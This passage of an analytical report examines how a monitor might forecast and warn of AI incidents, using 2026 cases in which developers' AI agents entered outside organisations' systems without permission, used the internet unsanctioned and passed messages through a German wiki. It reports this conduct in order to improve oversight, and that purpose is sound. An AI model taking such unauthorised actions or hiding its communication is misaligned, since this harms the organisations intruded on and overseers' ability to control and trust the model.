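Sentinel therefore beats coin-tossing, but rai and NunoSempere concede that it is unclear what else to compare the score with, since they don't select questions by difficulty. How good the score is depends on how often the events in the questions happened. If 23% of them did, always answering "23%" would match Sentinel's score. If only 10% did, always answering "10%" would score 0.09 and easily beat it. If half of them did, Sentinel's forecasters showed real skill.

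The score also covers questions on many subjects and doesn't measure how early the forecasts came, so it can't show whether Sentinel would give useful warning of an AI disaster. Such disasters are probably too rare for any forecaster to have a track record of predicting them.

A fixed list of indicators misses dangers that nobody thought of. Forecasters may overreact to a week of dramatic news, and readers can't always trace a probability back to the evidence. A monitor can combine the two methods by requiring forecasters to estimate a probability whenever an indicator is met. Both methods still depend on somebody making the evidence public.

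### How many alerts would be right

Suppose a monitor's rule raises an alert in 80% of the months that come just before an incident, and in 20% of other months. Only 5% of months come just before an incident. These numbers are invented, but a rule this good would be a considerable achievement. Over 1,000 months it would give these results:

| | Incident follows | No incident follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
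| **Alert** | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| **No alert** | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alerts are right. Quiet months outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces most of the alerts. The rule is still informative, because an incident follows about 17% of months with an alert and only 1.3% of months without one.

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of quiet months with an alert by the share of dangerous months with an alert. Here it is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A rule that raised alerts at random would have a ratio of 1. The measure comes from *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998) by Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart. They studied 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 and counted a signal as right if a crisis followed within 24 months. For each indicator, they chose the threshold that gave the lowest ratio.

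A low ratio doesn't by itself make alerts trustworthy, because it doesn't account for how common incidents are. With a ratio of 0.25, about 4% of alerts would be right if 1% of months came before an incident, and 63% if 30% did. A monitor needs to estimate this base rate before it can explain what an alert means.

A stricter rule would raise fewer false alarms but miss more incidents. Suppose it gives an alert in 40% of dangerous months and 2% of quiet ones. Over 1,000 months, 20 of its 39 alerts would be correct, but it would miss 30 of the 50 dangerous months. Which rule is better depends on the cost of responding. Assume that each response to a correct alert prevents $10 million of damage.

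| Cost of responding to one alert | Net benefit of the first rule | Net benefit of the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $170 million | $161 million |
| $2 million | A loss of $60 million | $122 million |

It makes sense to accept many false alarms when the response takes little effort, such as asking a company a question, but the stricter rule is better when the response is disruptive, such as halting a product.

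An alert also has to arrive early enough to be useful, and how early depends on who has to act. A company can stop a test within hours, while a legislature may need a year.

### Why a single risk index can hide a change

A monitor could give each event a weight and publish the monthly total. In this hypothetical index, positive numbers mean more risk.

| Component | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of new models | +1 | +5 |
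| Changes in commitments | +1 | +1 |
| Outside scrutiny | −1 | −5 |
| **Index** | **+1** | **+1** |

In July a developer released a model that was much better at hacking, and new outside evaluators began work. The index doesn't move because the two changes cancel out in the total, so someone who saw only the total would miss both. But the model is available now, while the evaluators may not find anything for months.

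Events also tend to happen together. A large release can bring a new system card, a revised framework and a cloud agreement in the same week, so an index may count one decision several times. The index's weights are also hard to defend, especially if they were chosen after an incident. It is safer to publish the components side by side and let forecasters judge what they mean together for a particular outcome.

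### The incidents of 2026

The table lists incidents by the date they became public. The last four come from news reports that Pistillo and colleagues cite, and "by" before a date means the incident was public no later than that date.

| What happened | When | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data | From 11 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 5 days; 10 days |
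| Three Anthropic models gained access to three organisations' systems | Earliest in April; others undated | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Unconfirmed | 4 August | Unknown |
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems | January | Early September | 7 to 8 months |
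| Google's Gemini hacked three companies | Unconfirmed | By 18 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI's systems interfered with US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | Weeks or months |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website | Unconfirmed | By 17 November | Unknown |
| Meta's AI hacked another company | Unconfirmed | By 17 November | Unknown |

Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, detected the intrusion and announced it before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. The main one was a research model that the company never intended to release. A record based only on developers' announcements would have been five days late, so it also needs to include victims' statements.

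However, victims don't always notice an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had detected the activity.

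The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some. In August, while gathering material for METR's independent investigation, Anthropic found the January incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Reuters reported the fourth incident in early September. The agreement with METR therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had published anything.

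In these cases, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Anthropic published six days after finding its first three incidents. Companies aren't always this quick. Pistillo and colleagues cite a *Fortune* report that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

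Because companies began looking harder for incidents in July, a chart of disclosures would rise steeply after that month even if incidents had been equally common all year. To measure a trend in incidents, a monitor has to use the dates they occurred and know which earlier months each company has searched.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw agents using the internet without permission and exchanging messages in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this behaviour was. It was the kind of indication that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had described in February, but outsiders learned of it only on 26 August.

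First accounts of an incident can also change. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had wrongly been told they had no internet access. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had shown bias in reasoning about whether their surroundings were real. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed.

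Pistillo and colleagues write that all the incidents they list originated in internal deployment. That fits the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic if internal deployment includes testing, but not the incident at the UK institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident as the institute's own test, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. A developer's internal controls can't prevent every accident once outsiders have a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

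### Testing rules that someone could have written in January

Imagine that a monitor had chosen the following outcome in January 2026: within 90 days, an AI agent running on a listed developer's model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. The monitor decides to raise an alert whenever one of these four things happens:

- a developer places a model in a higher cybersecurity risk level than any of its earlier models
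- a developer weakens a promise to pause
- a developer makes an agreement to supply a military
- an outside evaluator with inside access reports a serious weakness in a developer's control of its AI agents.

The table applies these rules to the main public events before the intrusion at Hugging Face. It doesn't include every event from those months, so the true number of alerts could be higher.

| Date in 2026 | Public event | Alert? |
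|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity | Yes: risk level |
| February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
| February | Microsoft revises its safety framework | No |
| 24 February | Anthropic weakens its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes: pause |
| 28 February | OpenAI announces its agreement with the Pentagon | Yes: military |
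| March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | No |
| April | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 but withholds the more capable Mythos | No |
| 1 May | OpenAI and seven other companies formalise agreements for classified military networks | Yes: military |
| 19 May | METR reports that agents inside four developers could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Yes: evaluator |
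| June | Anthropic publishes the system card for Claude Mythos 5 | No |
| By June | xAI replaces its numerical limit on lying with a general commitment | No |

The April entry shows how a narrow rule can miss an important event. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous, but its policy had no cybersecurity level to raise. A rule that raises a warning when a company withholds a model would have detected this event, but it would be easy to add such a rule in hindsight, just because Mythos is now famous.

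The rules produce five alerts. Whether the alerts were right depends on the date of the assessment, and on whether an alert about one developer counts as correct when the incident happens at another.

| Alert | Expires | As known on 29 July | As known on 30 July | On 30 July, same developer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February, risk level | 6 May | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 24 February, pause | 25 May | Wrong | Right | Right |
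| 28 February, military | 29 May | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 1 May, military | 30 July | Right | Right | Right |
| 19 May, evaluator | 17 August | Right | Right | Right |

Someone who tested the rules on 29 July, when only the Hugging Face incident was public, would have found two of the five alerts right. Anthropic's disclosure the next day would have raised this to all five, because at least one of the incidents it disclosed happened in April. If the alert and the incident must involve the same developer, three of the five are right.

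Even five out of five would be no evidence that the rules worked. Of the 160 days from 1 February to 10 July, at least 149 fell within the 90 days before an incident that is now public, so an alert on a randomly chosen day would have been right at least 93% of the time. The remaining days, 11 at most, are too few to calculate a useful false-alarm rate or noise-to-signal ratio.

Some rules also have a more plausible link to the outcome than others. A military contract has no obvious link to agents escaping from tests, yet both alerts of this type would have counted as correct. Weakening a promise to pause has a more plausible link, but there is no evidence that it contributed to the incidents in April. The link is more plausible still for the cybersecurity classification, because a model has to be good at hacking before it can do this kind of damage. But the classification came 156 days before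 the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the alert would have expired by then.

METR's report is the strongest candidate. It came 53 days before that intrusion and concerned agents acting without permission. It also covered the four developers that later had incidents, but they are among the largest, so a list of developers likely to have incidents would have included them anyway. The report drew on confidential access, so it is evidence for outside evaluation more than for watching companies' public conduct. METR also concluded that agents probably couldn't make a rogue deployment hard to stop, which a reader in May could reasonably have found reassuring.

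In the period that Borri and colleagues studied, five large providers together released about one model a month, so a rule that raised a 90-day alert after every release would have kept an alert active almost constantly.

The January incident came before all the events in the table, so these rules could not have raised an alert before it. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month. The company acknowledges that it had no warning from its pre-release tests of misbehaviour this serious, so a public summary of those tests could hardly have alerted anyone else. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, including reckless actions by Mythos Preview, but a rule that raised an alert for every such description would probably do so at many releases.

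A few incidents in one year can't show whether the method works, and these incidents aren't fully independent. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and several cases came to light only because OpenAI's did. By comparison, Kaminsky and colleagues studied 76 currency crises. A fairer test of AI warnings would need several years, a rarer outcome such as damage above a stated amount, and rules that nobody changes after seeing the results.

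The nearest published forecast, from Sentinel, gives a 14% chance of $15 billion in damage by April 2027. None of the accounts of these incidents describes damage close to that amount, so they don't meet the forecast's threshold. Many small incidents could happen without meeting it, so anyone who wants to track them needs a separate forecast question.

### How companies may respond to being watched

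A company that knows which indicators a monitor tracks can change what it publishes without changing how it behaves. It can avoid making a promise that it might later have to weaken, choose vaguer names for risk levels, or describe an incident in a long technical document instead of an announcement. Scoring can also lead companies to disclose more, as they did in response to the Transparency Index. But a monitor may then mistake better reporting for better practice, or conclude that a company has become more dangerous when it is only reporting more honestly.

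Economists have studied when companies voluntarily reveal bad news. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981, outsiders know that a company has the relevant information, and the company can prove what it discloses at no cost. If outsiders assume the worst about any company that stays silent, nearly every company does better by disclosing. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning fails if outsiders can't tell whether the company has the information, because a silent company might have bad news or might not know.

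AI developers are in the second situation. Before 23 July, Anthropic said nothing about break-ins because it didn't know about them, but outsiders couldn't have known whether it was hiding them. A record should include searches as well as incidents, and give the period covered, the number of transcripts and the findings for each search. Anthropic's report of four incidents after a search of about 481 million transcripts is much more informative than a competitor's silence.

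Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would punish those that search hardest. It is better to record who found each incident, how long it had gone unnoticed, and how long the company took to publish it. It is fair to criticize a company for disclosing slowly once it knows the facts, but an incident it found through its own search is partly a sign that its monitoring has improved.

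Keeping the indicators secret would make them harder to evade, but then nobody could check that the monitor had chosen them in advance. The monitor could publish a hash of the rules in January and the rules themselves at the end of the year, so that anyone could confirm the text hadn't changed. The monitor should still publish the outcomes it is trying to predict, because companies can do little harm by working to avoid those.

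### Who can act on a warning

The developer can usually act fastest. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in September in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. No outside monitor working from public documents could respond that quickly. An outsider can help earlier by asking whether a company has checked that its test environments are closed and whether it searches old transcripts for incidents.

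Possible victims can act without the developer's permission. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. A warning that hacking by AI agents has become more likely could lead companies to check for exposed passwords and watch their networks more closely, which is worth doing even if the warning is wrong.

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", which would bring extra duties for the developer. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The European Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or have the developer withdraw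 it from the market.

The Act gives ordinary observers no formal right to trigger a qualified alert, but they can send evidence to members of the panel. A dated record with archived sources would be useful because the panel has to justify its suspicion. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover a research model used only inside an American company, such as the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

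In California, the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This helps after serious harm, but the law's narrow definition excludes many near misses and all mere warnings. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers over AI, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give such powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A House member introduced the second bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The quality of warnings would matter more if officials could shut systems down, because a false alarm could then be very expensive.

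Private groups can spread a warning but can't compel anyone to act on it. Sentinel's readers include staff of AI companies and the US government. In 2025 it wanted to build an alert system and a fund for emergencies, but it gave emergency response less attention because it lacked money.

The recipient of a warning needs to know exactly what the monitor expects to happen and what it is asking for. In this invented example, Developer A removed its promise of outside testing and then released a model that is better at hacking.

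| Part of the warning | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An AI agent running on Developer A's model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission |
| Window | 1 May to 31 July |
| Probability | 12%; the same forecasters gave 7% for the previous three months |
| Evidence | The old and new promises; the new model's hacking results; no named outside tester |
| Main doubt | Developer A may have private testing that it hasn't disclosed |
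| Sent to | Developer A, the EU's AI Office and two companies that host its models |
| Request | Developer A confirms who tested the model and whether its test environments are closed |
| Withdraw if | An outside evaluator confirms both |

The request imposes little burden, which is appropriate when the forecasters put the chance of such an event at 12%. If Developer A refuses to answer, the monitor should record the refusal and ask the forecasters again before requesting anything more drastic.
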